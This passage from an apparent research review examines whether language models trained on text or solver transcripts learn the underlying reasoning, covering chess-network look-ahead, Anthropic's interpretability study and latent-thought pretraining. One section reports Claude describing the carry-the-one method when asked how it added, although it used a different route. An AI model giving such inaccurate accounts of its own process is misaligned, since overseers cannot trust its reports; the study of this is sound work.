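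The transcripts were correct, but models trained on them did consistently worse than models trained on the answers. Transcripts are longer, so a fixed budget of tokens covers fewer problems, but Sileo and colleagues found that this wasn't the main reason. Models trained on the answers did better whether or not the training budgets were equal, and shortening the transcripts didn't change the ranking. They don't report the size of the difference.

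Their explanation is that training on answers teaches a model to see a problem as a whole, such as how a string fits together or where a route could go, while training on transcripts teaches it the solver's bookkeeping. They don't conclude that reasoning steps are harmful in general. All their models also received ordinary instruction data that included step-by-step reasoning, so the experiment shows the effect of adding transcripts to training data that already contained some reasoning.

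### Why the same search helped in one experiment and hurt in another

Yang and colleagues and Sileo and colleagues both trained models on the steps of breadth-first search, with opposite results. This may be because they measured different things. Yang and colleagues tested whether their model could find its way through new mazes. Sileo and colleagues tested whether training on parsing and path-finding made a model better at predicting ordinary web pages and the text of difficult language tasks that don't call for an algorithm. Training on the steps of an algorithm may help a model carry out that algorithm without helping it with other tasks.

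The experiments also differed in whether the model could produce intermediate steps when tested. The maze imitator produced its snapshots before choosing a move. In the other experiment, the model was scored on the probability it gave to the correct text, without writing any reasoning first. That test suited a model that had learned to go straight to the answer, but a model that had learned to solve problems by writing out steps couldn't use that skill.

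The studies also differed in whether the models needed the steps at all. With 32 positions, the transformer could not learn parity from answers alone, so anything that broke the problem into smaller steps helped a lot. Sileo and colleagues deliberately chose difficulty levels at which their models could make progress from answers. Those answers also contained more information than "odd" or "even". The answer to a parsing problem was the list of grammar rules in the order they applied, and the answer to a path problem was the path itself, so both already showed part of the structure.

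The bookkeeping may have been a poor thing to imitate. Each snapshot in the maze followed from the last by a simple local change, but a parser's transcript refers back to entries scattered over hundreds of tokens. The models that guided the design of *Reasoning Core* had only 360 million and about a billion parameters. If they couldn't reproduce the transcripts reliably, the steps could have hurt, according to Altabaa and colleagues' theory. The results of *TraceForge* also fit this explanation, since its students learned far more from some traces than from others even when the answers were identical.

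These explanations don't exclude one another, and we can't tell from the published results how much each contributes. A fairly cheap experiment would separate the first two from the rest. Researchers could give both kinds of model new parsing and path problems and let them write as much as they needed before answering. If the models trained on transcripts did better, the steps would have taught them the task, but too little of that learning would have carried over to other text. If they did worse even then, the problem would be in the transcripts or in the models' ability to learn from them.

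## Whether a model can recover the reasoning from its products

A model that predicts a writer's text well may have learned to reason as the writer did, found another way to reach the same words, or learned only what such text usually looks like. Test scores often don't distinguish these possibilities, because all three can produce the same answer to a familiar question. They differ in their answers to unfamiliar questions and in the computations inside the network, which researchers have begun to examine.

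### Can predicting a text be harder than writing it?

In April 2023, some people assumed that a system trained to predict human writing could become at most as capable as the humans who wrote it. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that this was a mistake. (GPT is OpenAI's name for its language models.)

One of his examples is a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. A line of it might read

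```
8051, 83, 97
```

Whoever wrote the line "8051 = 83 × 97" probably chose 83 and 97 and multiplied them. A model reading from left to right has to factorise 8051 to predict the 83. If it tried each prime in turn, it would succeed on the 23rd attempt. With large enough primes, multiplying is still easy, but no known method lets an ordinary computer factorise the product in a practical amount of time. Yudkowsky didn't expect GPTs to factorise such numbers. The example shows only that predicting a text can take more ability than producing it.

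The difficulty comes from the order of the numbers, as in the path task. If the page listed the primes first, the model would only have to multiply. Only the first prime is hard to find, because once 83 is on the page, a single division gives 97.

Yudkowsky also mentions the results section of a scientific paper, where the author copied down what the experiment showed. A model that predicted those results in advance would have to understand the subject better than the author did. Other texts took their authors hours or days to write, while the model has a fixed amount of computation to predict each token. Even mistakes are harder to predict than to make, and someone who can predict a colleague's errors isn't necessarily prone to them.

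He concluded that the training task keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. He also concluded that it would be surprising if the models ended up thinking as humans do, because the task differs from anything humans do.

### What the training task leaves open

The replies mostly accepted the first conclusion. They objected to reasoning from the difficulty of a task to what a model learns from it.

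Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, compared the argument to a game of rock, paper, scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which is arguably harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program can win a third of its games by choosing moves at random. Language models are also far from perfect prediction, so we can infer little about them from how difficult perfect prediction would be.

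Christiano also described two ways to get a forecast from a model. It can predict the outcome of a news story directly, or it can predict what a person would write while thinking the story through, and we can use that person's conclusion. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps that people wrote down, and these steps help the model for the same reasons they help people. He expected each method to be better in some ways, since a model also has tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack.

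Another researcher, Jan Kulveit, replied that human brains also predict their sensory input, and that this task has no upper limit on difficulty either. In his view, what a system learns depends on its limited resources. The most efficient way to predict a systematic error may be to repeat the faulty reasoning behind it, which would make a model more like a human. A random slip would take too many resources to predict, so the model would ignore it.

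Yudkowsky explained in the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that he was answering people who thought imitation could never produce abilities beyond those in the text. That narrower argument holds up. But a later reviewer objected that the title is a claim about the models themselves, while the argument supports only a claim about their training task.

The blogger Scott Alexander makes the same distinction in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Evolution shaped the human brain by selecting for survival and reproduction, but people doing arithmetic aren't thinking about either. Similarly, knowing a model's training objective isn't enough to know what computation training produced. So neither Yudkowsky's second conclusion nor the claim that models only match surface patterns follows from the objective alone.

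### Chess without search

Chess is a cleaner test than prose because the expert can be a program whose method researchers know, the whole position is visible, and anyone can check whether a move was good.

Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess programs, examines large numbers of continuations before it moves. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of this skill a transformer could learn from Stockfish's evaluations alone. The researchers took about 530 million positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each. This would have taken a single copy of the program about 24 years. The transformer then learned to predict the estimates from the position and the move. To play, it scored every legal move and chose the best, without exploring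 any continuations.

| Player | Explores continuations? | Puzzles solved | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (270 million parameters) | No | 95.4% | 2299 |
| Leela Chess Zero, network only | No | 88.6% | 2292 |
| Leela Chess Zero with search | Yes | 99.6% | 2858 |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move | Yes | 99.8% | 2711 |

The ratings come from a tournament among the programs. The 412-point rating gap between the transformer and Stockfish means that the stronger player should take about 91 per cent of the points in their games. The transformer reached a rating of 2895, grandmaster level, in fast online games against people. Memorization can't explain these results, because only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

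In a smaller version of the experiment, a network that saw only Stockfish's chosen move solved 65.7 per cent of the puzzles, while one that saw an estimate for every legal move solved 83.3 per cent. This fits the other evidence on omitted steps, because the estimates record how Stockfish rated the moves it rejected, which a list of finished games leaves out. But most of the benefit seems to come from quantity, since each position provides about 29 estimates and only one best move. When Ruoss and colleagues gave the networks equal amounts of data, the advantage largely disappeared.

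When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports how many moves the mate will take. The researchers converted all such reports to a 100 per cent chance of winning, which omitted the number of moves, so the transformer never learned that a mate in three is closer than a mate in five. As a result, it could switch between plans in winning positions and sometimes failed to finish the game. The researchers fixed this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the top five moves all looked winning, so the transformer's rating against people includes a little help from Stockfish.

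### Does the network look ahead?

These results show that a network can imitate the products of search very well, but not how it does so. It might recognise patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, or it might work out what happens next.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. Leela normally combines its network with a search that tries continuations and returns most often to the promising ones. The network learns to predict what share of the search's visits each move received. Its training data contain a summary of each search, but not the continuations it explored. If the network looks ahead, it has reconstructed some of the search process from the result.

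The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network didn't. In one, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. The network receives only the starting position, and it handles each of the 64 squares much as a language model handles a token. If it considers the rook move before choosing the knight move, its internal activity on h4 should affect the choice.

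To test this, they used a technique called activation patching:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the right move.
2. Change one detail of the position, such as a single pawn, so that the right move no longer works. Run the network again and save its internal activity.
3. Return to the original puzzle, but replace the activity on one square in one layer with the saved activity.
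4. Measure how far the probability of the right move falls.

In the tenth layer, replacing the activity on the square of the player's move after next (h4 in the example) had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The equivalent cut was only to about 37 per cent for the most sensitive of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the square of the immediate move.

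They also found a component that often carries information from the future move's square back to the immediate move's square through one number out of about 1.5 million of the same type. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that number to zero had an effect at least as large as cutting a probability from 50 to 18 per cent. A simple program that read the network's internal activity identified the future move 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when it read an untrained network.

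Jenner and colleagues cautioned that they had tested difficult positions that favour look-ahead and had followed only one line of play. Comparing several lines would be closer to search.

A later paper, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), found that the same network used information about moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, though the seventh seemed close to its limit. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often led the network to choose the other, as one would expect if it had considered both.

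### When the network finds the answer and plays something else

A network can contain a useful process without using its result in the final output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activity after each of the 15 layers of the chess network Leela into a choice of move, as though the network had stopped there. In many puzzles, a middle layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. Their selection criteria yielded 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and 23,601 solved ones. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles led to a forced checkmate.

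The look-ahead still worked on the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on them and found the same signs of future moves, with somewhat smaller effects. In 97 per cent of cases, a separate output of the network, which estimates the chance of winning, was higher for the right move than for the one the network chose.

Most of the right moves in the forgotten puzzles were sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quieter moves. The last layers appear to favour safe play, which is sensible in most positions. Pushing the network's activity away from safe play led it to solve 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. The late layers still help overall, because stopping one layer early cut the network's tournament rating from 2268 to 1670.

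The network's process only partly resembles the search used to train it. The search tries hundreds of continuations one after another, while the network has only 15 layers of computation. It learned a shallow look-ahead mixed with habits that sometimes override it. This is good evidence that training on products can recover some of the process. But the network trained on millions of games with one fixed goal and no hidden information, which are far more favourable conditions than learning from prose.

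### Rhymes and sums

For language models, the best-known evidence comes from *On the biology of a large language model*, Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced which internal features (patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning) led to particular outputs, then checked these findings by changing the features.

In one test, the first line of a rhyming couplet ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were active before the model had written any of the second line, whereas a model that only looked one word ahead would choose a rhyme only at the end of the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The planned word therefore helped to determine the words before it, although a finished poem doesn't record when the poet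 chose the rhyme.

This is relevant to the worry that next-token prediction can't teach planning, which Bachmann and Nagarajan illustrated with a story whose twist comes before its explanation. Planning a rhyme is much easier, because the rhyme is only a few words away and the poems a model trains on contain many examples.

To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes at once. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model instead produced a description of the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one.

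The model had learned to add and to explain addition, but as separate skills. Training rewarded it for correct sums and for explanations like those people write, but nothing required the explanations to match how it added. *How a LLM thinks*, a summary of the study, describes this as a lack of metacognition. The shoppers who explained their choice of stockings made a similar mistake by giving a plausible account of a process they couldn't observe.

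Another Anthropic study, which Alexander describes, examined how Claude predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. Claude can't see the edge of the page as a typist can, so it tracks the number of characters in the line, using a curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares this with the usual line length. It puts the line breaks in the right places by a method no typist uses.

These studies rule out the idea that language models only copy surface patterns. They also show that a model's process can resemble a writer's in some tasks and differ greatly in others, so researchers have to check each case. Their tools are limited, and the Anthropic team got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Claude was also trained further after pretraining, so its rhyme planning may not come from next-token prediction alone.

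### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

Text mostly leaves out the process of learning. A mathematician who spends months on a problem writes down their conclusions, but not the changes in their brain that made those conclusions possible. In March 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a model can't acquire the ability to learn in this way by imitating people who have it.

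Byrnes asks readers to imagine a program that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error, starting from random play and improving over a million rounds. An imitator watches the whole process and learns to predict each move. Developers then freeze the imitator's weights and let it play. The original program would continue to improve, perhaps discovering strategies nobody had seen, but Byrnes expects that the imitator wouldn't.

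The reason is the amount of computation. The original program changes its weights at every step, and each change builds on the ones before. An imitator with frozen weights would have to reproduce the effect of millions of these changes in its temporary internal activity. Byrnes accepts that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do this, and that real models can imitate a few learning steps. But he thinks the only practical way to find out where millions of steps lead is to run them, and a system that runs them is using the learning algorithm itself.

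His second thought experiment concerns linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. Suppose developers remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from a language model's training text, then include several textbooks on the subject in its prompt. Could the model answer difficult questions that the books don't cover, and develop the subject further?

Byrnes predicts that a model couldn't recover the reasoning from its products. The concepts in a subject like linear algebra build on one another, so a sentence about eigenvectors means nothing to a reader who doesn't understand matrix multiplication. A student learns the concepts in order, over weeks, until sentences that once looked like nonsense become easy to read. The model's weights don't change, so it has to work out the whole subject again for every token it writes.

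Byrnes goes further and says that the model would still fail even if the prompt included everything the inventors, Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, wrote while working out these ideas in the nineteenth century. If he is right, restoring the missing steps to the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because the model still has no way to absorb them. The claim doesn't apply to notes in the training data, since training on them would change the weights, and he thinks that models use concepts well when those concepts appeared many times in their training data.

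### Could the model write notes to itself?

The main reply is that a model doesn't have to do all its learning at once. It can write down what it has worked out, read it back and continue from there.

Whether this works depends on how a transformer passes information along. Each token goes through a fixed stack of layers. At any layer, the model can use what it computed for earlier tokens at the layer below, but not at higher layers. The most developed results, near the top of the stack, can return to the bottom only through the token the model writes. A model with D layers can therefore perform about D steps in sequence for one token, and up to about D × T if it writes T tokens. But each written token can carry at most about 17 bits if the model chooses it from a fixed vocabulary of 100,000.

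Critics of Byrnes think it may be enough for a model to write a clear explanation of an idea, such as a matrix. As the model processes it, the early layers could form a useful representation of the idea, which later tokens could draw on much as they draw on the weights. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to write explanations it can use well, and to look for a better one when it doesn't understand.

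Byrnes answers that the notes are just more textbook material. The books in the prompt presumably contain good explanations already, and if the model can't follow those, it won't follow its own. In his view, a human student's notes are useful because the student has changed since writing them, and the same notes would be of little use to the student's earlier self.

Byrnes and his critics disagree about how much a good explanation can achieve in one pass through a model's layers. Byrnes claims that no prompt could be good enough. This is a very strong claim, and he supports it with an intuition about how concepts build on one another rather than a proof. His critics concede that present models are bad at this kind of learning. Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it.

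As a middle course, developers could regularly retrain a model on its own notes. Byrnes agrees that this would count as a learning algorithm because it would change the weights, but he doubts it would lead to useful new concepts. It also wouldn't contradict his main claim, because the learning would come from the retraining and not from having imitated a learner.

### What algorithm distillation showed

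The research closest to the Breakout example is algorithm distillation, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022. They recorded reinforcement learning programs improving at many small tasks, then trained a transformer to predict the programs' next actions from these long histories. The transformer got better at new tasks as it played them, even with its weights frozen, so it seemed to have learned how to learn.

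Byrnes considers this misleading because the new tasks were so similar to the old ones. If tasks differ mainly in where a reward is hidden, an imitator can do well by learning to look for the reward and then return to it. He compares the imitator to someone who beats a video game monster in five minutes after watching a friend take an hour to find its weak point. That person has learned about the monster from the friend but may be no better at learning in general.

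Later systems have used more varied tasks. GLA learned from a single task whose inputs and controls researchers had scrambled in many ways, and it could then make progress on other tasks. A critic of Byrnes first took one of GLA's graphs as proof that it had outperformed the teacher it imitated. The critic withdrew the claim because the graph covered only the early part of the teacher's training, and GLA had probably learned from later recordings too. Another system, OmniRL, trained on randomly generated tasks and adapted to unfamiliar ones, but didn't beat good programs trained specifically for them.

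Byrnes has suggested a better test. Researchers could stop recording while the teacher is still improving, train the imitator on the recordings, and see whether it goes on to outperform anything in them. If it did so by finding strategies the teacher hadn't yet tried, that would be strong evidence against his view.

Frozen networks can learn simple things as they go. The on-policy imitators in the slot machine problem worked out which arm was best from the results of their own pulls. But they only had to identify one of five possibilities, while Byrnes is concerned with learning that builds one idea on another many times. Existing experiments show that imitation can produce a learner for a limited family of problems, but nobody has yet shown one that keeps improving as its teacher would.

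### What mathematical proofs can show

In the discussion of his argument, Byrnes said mathematicians seemed to agree that language models hadn't so far produced useful new conceptual frameworks. One critic pointed to a newly published system in which a language model wrote proofs and a program called Lean checked whether every step was valid. The critic thought this resembled the way human mathematics advances, and became more confident that models could learn from their own output, though the system probably didn't show a model inventing useful concepts.

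Byrnes replied that people did mathematics long before such programs existed, so the system depended on a source of truth that human mathematicians had managed without.

A new proof shows that a model can do more than repeat its training text, but it doesn't settle Byrnes's narrower claims. Current models have had reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show what imitation alone can teach. And if the proof concerns a long-studied problem, the model's weights already hold the surrounding concepts, which the weights of the model in the linear algebra experiment do not. To test Byrnes's claim, researchers would need to know how many new concepts a proof introduced and whether the model could build on them without further training.

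### From human search to model search

The evidence from chess, rhymes and sums helps with an argument that seems natural at first:

1. People can search for ways to reach almost any goal they are given.
2. Language models learn from what people write.
3. Therefore language models contain a similar all-purpose search.

The conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow, because the argument assumes that a model which learns to predict the products of a process also learns the process. Claude predicted correct sums, and even the usual explanation of how to get them, without using the usual method. The models in the path task learned to guess, although working backwards would have given them the answers. Leela's network did learn some look-ahead, so the assumption sometimes holds, but it needs evidence in each case.

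Even a network that searches may not have an all-purpose search. Leela's look-ahead serves one goal under one set of rules, and nothing suggests that the network could use it to plan a journey or to lose a game as quickly as possible. An all-purpose search has to take the goal as an input, so when the goal changes, the same machinery should look for a way to reach the new one.

Good evidence would therefore start with a mechanism inside a language model that represents possible actions and their consequences. Changing those representations should change what the model does, as it did in Leela. The model should also use the same mechanism in unrelated tasks, such as planning a journey and finding a proof. Most importantly, if researchers replaced the representation of one goal with that of another, the model should produce a sensible plan for the new goal, even when that goal is rare in its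 training data. The rhyme experiment is a small step in this direction, since changing the planned word changed the line leading up to it, but it involved only one kind of goal and a plan a few words long.

Good performance on difficult new problems doesn't show that a model searches internally, because the search may take place on the page. A model can write down an idea, test it, reject it and try another, as the models trained on records of search did in the number game Countdown. Christiano's distinction applies here, since such a model may be copying the steps people take when they search, one at a time, with no search inside the network between one token and the next. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants the problem solved, but it matters a great deal to someone who hopes to find out what a model is planning by reading what it writes.

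To connect a search of this kind to human text, researchers would also have to look for it before and after reinforcement learning. If a model that had only been pretrained already had the mechanism, it would probably have learned it from the text. If the mechanism appeared only later, the model would have developed it through its own attempts, and people's ability to search would explain very little.

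## Filling in the missing thoughts

A language model can read a text and guess the unrecorded reasoning behind it. Researchers have added such guesses to training data so that a model learns from both the text and the guessed reasoning. This has greatly improved small models' scores on mathematics tests. It is much less clear whether the guessed reasoning resembles what the writers actually thought.

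### Guessing the thoughts behind a passage

The fullest account of the method is in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*. Let X be a passage and Z the thoughts that led to it. The method needs a joint model, which gives the probability of thinking Z and then writing X:

```
p(Z, X) = p(Z) · p(X | Z)
```

It also needs a guesser, q(Z | X), which reads the finished passage and proposes thoughts that could have led to it. Both also use the text before the passage, though these formulas omit it. One network learns both jobs, as follows.

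1. The researchers cut each document into passages of about eight sentences.
2. They give GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, each passage and the text just before it, and ask for the missing background knowledge and the reasoning behind each claim.
3. They place the thoughts either before or after the passage, at random, with a marker to show which.
4. They train the network on the combined text by ordinary next-token prediction.

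When the thoughts come before the passage, the network learns to generate the thoughts and then the passage, which is the joint model. It learns to guess the thoughts from the passage when they come after it.

One of the web pages explains principal component analysis, a way of finding the directions in which data vary most. The page says that the data must be shifted so that their average is zero, but not why. GPT-4o-mini's thought adds that the variances would otherwise be misleading. This is hidden computation, because a reader who knew some statistics could have worked it out.

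The researchers tested the method on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and no special training in mathematics. They trained it on 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages with a budget of 8 billion tokens, so it saw the same material several times. MATH consists of competition problems, and GSM8K consists of school word problems.

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 5.74% | 5.76% |
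| 8 billion tokens of pages without repetition | 11.18% | 13.27% |
| Paraphrases of the pages | 11.06% | 12.43% |
| Paraphrases with step-by-step reasoning | 19.36% | 21.08% |
| Original pages with inferred thoughts | 25.38% | 33.59% |

The thoughts helped more than having about 16 times as much human text. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the paraphrases and the thoughts, so its greater ability doesn't explain why the last row beats the one above it.

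Another comparison suggests that the thoughts can help without explaining the passage next to them. When the researchers mixed the thoughts with unrelated passages, the MATH score fell only to 22.38 per cent, although the GSM8K score fell to 20.17. This version also had no separate, marked space for thoughts, and removing that space from the full method during the tests alone lowered its scores to 20.34 and 22.97 per cent. Much of the benefit on MATH therefore seems to come from reading a lot of clear reasoning, whatever text it accompanies.

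### Three rounds without a stronger teacher

An obvious objection is that TinyLlama was learning mathematics from GPT-4o-mini and not from the web pages. To answer it, the researchers had the small model write its own thoughts. They first trained it on 240 million tokens of pages with GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, so that it knew what a thought should look like. They then repeated this cycle on 1.92 billion tokens of other pages:

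1. The current model, acting as the guesser, writes four candidate thoughts for each passage.
2. The same model, acting as the joint model, gives each candidate a weight.
3. The training program picks one candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
4. The researchers train a fresh copy of TinyLlama on the passages and the chosen thoughts. This copy writes the thoughts in the next round.

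The weight is

```
w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X) = p(Z) · p(X | Z) / q(Z | X)
```

A thought scores well if it is natural at that point and makes the passage likely. Dividing by q corrects for thoughts that the guesser proposes only because it has seen the passage.

For example, one problem asks for the larger of two consecutive square numbers that differ by 35. The answer is 324, because (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1, which makes n 17 and the larger square 18². The probabilities below are invented and far larger than those of real sentences.

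| Candidate thought | p(Z) | p(X given Z) | q(Z given X) | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The derivation above | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 93% |
| "This is about squares" | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 5% |
| "The answer is 324" | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 2% |

The last thought predicts the answer almost perfectly, but few people would think it right after reading the question. The guesser proposes it often because it is given the answer, and the weight corrects for this.

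The formula also has a mathematical justification. Averaged over the guesser's proposals, the weight equals the total probability of the passage by every possible route:

```
Σ_Z q(Z | X) · p(Z, X) / q(Z | X) = Σ_Z p(Z, X) = p(X)
```

This is the sum over hidden thoughts that an imitator of text has to learn, and it is far too long to calculate directly. With enough candidates, the selected thought follows the distribution p(Z | X), which describes the hidden thoughts behind the passage if the model itself had written it. More candidates should therefore produce better thoughts. When the researchers tried one, two, four and eight candidates, the MATH score rose with each increase.

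The model's MATH score improved for three rounds and then levelled off. When the researchers fine-tuned each round's model on MATH problems before testing it, the improvement continued into a fourth round. The models also scored higher than one given the same amount of training on the pages without thoughts. On GSM8K, scores without fine-tuning fell from round to round but stayed above those of models trained on the pages alone. The researchers suspect that so much mathematical text made the model worse at understanding ordinary language.

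This partly answers the objection. GPT-4o-mini supplied no new thoughts after the start, so the later improvement must have come from the cycle. But the model began with several hundred million tokens of GPT-4o-mini's reasoning, and the experiment doesn't show that it could have started without them.

### Earlier and later methods

The idea of training a model on its own reasoning is older. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used questions with known answers instead of ordinary text. They showed GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples and had it write reasoning and an answer for each training question. They kept the reasoning if the answer was right. If it was wrong, they gave the model the right answer and asked for reasoning that led to it, then removed the hint from the training example. They fine-tuned the original model on everything they had kept and repeated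 the process. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 72.5 per cent, compared with 60.0 per cent when they fine-tuned it on answers alone.

*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) extended this to ordinary web text, where there is no answer to check. A model with 7 billion parameters wrote a short thought after every token, and training rewarded a thought if it raised the probability of the next few tokens more than other thoughts at the same place did. The model's score on GSM8K rose from 5.9 to 10.9 per cent without any training on that test. The thoughts made little difference for most tokens and helped most with those that were hard to predict, such as the start of the next step in a proof.

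In 2025, researchers developed this into a stage of pretraining. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) rewards a model's reasoning when it leads to the correct next token. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, instead measure how much the thought helped:

```
reward = log p(next token | text so far, thought) − log p̄(next token | text so far)
```

Here p̄ is the probability from a slightly older, averaged copy of the model that predicts without thinking. A thought that raises the probability of the right token from 0.02 to 0.10 gets a reward of ln 5, or about 1.61. Training a model with 12 billion parameters this way raised its average score on a set of mathematics and science tests from 42.81 to 61.32 per cent.

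Hatamizadeh and colleagues also trained two copies of a smaller model on the same text, one in the ordinary way and one with thoughts, which gives a better idea of what the thoughts contributed. The ordinary copy averaged 30.85 per cent and the one with thoughts 36.03. Nearly all of the difference was in science, where the scores were 32.01 and 39.68. In mathematics they were 30.77 and 31.74, so most of the improvement there came from training on more of the text.

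Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, use a simpler method without rewards. They ask a model to imitate an expert thinking through a document, then append the result to the document. An 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on these longer documents scored 21.8 per cent on MATH, against 9.1 per cent for one trained on the original documents alone. Both models used 100 billion training tokens, so the first was trained on only about a third as many documents.

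*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) combines imitation with rewards. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, inserts thoughts into web pages, and a smaller one learns to predict the pages and thoughts together. The smaller model then reads the start of a page and writes its own thoughts and a continuation. It earns a reward if gpt-oss-120b judges that the continuation matches the original closely enough.

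Tan and colleagues then gave several versions of Llama-3-8B the same reinforcement learning on mathematics questions. The version that went through both stages averaged 38.4 per cent on five tests. The version that had only imitated the inserted thoughts averaged 34.8 per cent, while one trained on the unaltered pages averaged 16.5 per cent and one with no extra training averaged 12.0 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from imitating a much stronger model's thoughts.

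The same imitation harmed Qwen3-8B, which started out better at reasoning. Its average across five scores fell from 59.0 per cent to 42.9 after the extra training, below the 47.4 it reached with unaltered pages. The reward stage raised the average to 59.5. (These averages are calculated from the individual scores and differ from the averages printed in the paper.) Wang and colleagues also saw larger gains in Llama models than in Qwen models, and suggest that Qwen's pretraining already contained more reasoning. If so, added thoughts are most useful to models whose pretraining contained little reasoning.

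Most of these studies judge the method by test scores. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, asked whether thoughts help a model predict ordinary web text, a benefit that *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* had not found. They split each page at up to 32 points and had Llama 3.1 8B write a thought at each point to connect the text before it with the text after it. A model with 300 million parameters trained on these long documents predicted new pages as well as if it had trained on 1.80 times as much real text. The figure was 1.48 with paraphrases, and 1.64 when they joined all the paraphrases of a page into one long document. So part of the advantage comes from the length of the documents rather than the thoughts.

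Kim and colleagues also tested whether the student was only catching up with a stronger teacher. If it were, a more capable student should gain less from the same teacher, but when they made the student five times larger, it gained more.

### Are these the writer's thoughts?

None of these papers compares the inferred thoughts with a record of what the writer was thinking. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* describes GPT-4o-mini's output as a stand-in for the real thoughts. The weights and rewards favour thoughts that make the text easier to predict, but many different thoughts can do that for the same passage.

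The results suggest that thoughts can be useful without being the writer's. Wang and colleagues ask for an expert reader's thoughts and place them after the document, so the thoughts can't help predict it. They still more than doubled the MATH score. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the reasoning that had led to a given answer. Compared with the standard prompt, using this model raised five of eight test scores and lowered the other three. Replacing the standard thought-writer with a smaller, less capable model helped more, raising six of the eight. If the gains came from fidelity to the original reasoning, the model trained to reconstruct it should have had the clearer advantage.

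Some helpful thoughts contain hardly any reasoning. In one of the *Quiet-STaR* examples, a page about proofs says that one part of the task tends to be the "trickiest for students". The model's thought just before these words includes "the more difficult". The thought helps because it nearly paraphrases what comes next, but it includes no reason why that part is harder.

Checking the final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a model can guess correctly a fifth of the time. In the *STaR* experiments, Zelikman and colleagues found cases where the model restated what the question required and asserted that its choice met the requirement, without explaining why. When they sampled the reasoning more randomly to get more right answers, more of those answers came with wrong reasoning. After the model was trained on these answers, its written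 working for addition problems became nonsensical.

### Why the false starts stay missing

A model that writes the missing thoughts after reading the conclusion has little reason to include failed attempts. The prompt in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* further discourages them because it specifies "concise, simple, and declarative language" in which every word is informative. Few comments in the windmill thread would meet that standard.

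Given the finished windmill proof, such a writer might explain that a line with half the points on each side is useful because the count never changes. This is correct, and a model that reads it first will find the proof much easier to predict. But the people in the thread took over an hour to put that idea together. The unexplained jump is now in the thought instead of the proof, and a model that has only the problem will find the thought about as hard to produce as the proof.

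The cycle of sampling and weighting probably won't restore the false starts. Weighting can only select from the candidates that the guesser generates, and the guesser learned from direct explanations. The joint model learned from them too, so it would assign a long detour a low probability.

The direct evidence on this point is thin. In *STaR*, the model's solutions to GSM8K problems had the same number of calculation steps as the human solutions in 53 to 57 per cent of cases, and usually fewer when they differed. The model solved one seven-step problem in a single step by ignoring redundant information. But it wrote nearly all of these solutions without seeing the answer, so hindsight can't be the main reason some were shorter. The human solutions also had no false starts for the model to leave out.

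*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) makes a closer comparison, using 630 steps from recordings of ten students talking through chemistry problems. The main model was GPT-4.1, and the paper's subtitle describes the result as "Overly Coherent, Verbose, and Confident". One would expect this from a system that learned mostly from finished text, although the sample is small and covers only one subject.

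Asking people which reasoning looks better would probably make the problem worse. Zelikman and colleagues had 20 people rank explanations for CommonsenseQA answers, and they were 74 per cent more likely to prefer the model's explanations to those written by humans. The researchers thought this showed how hard it is to get good explanations from people, not that the model reasoned as well as people do.

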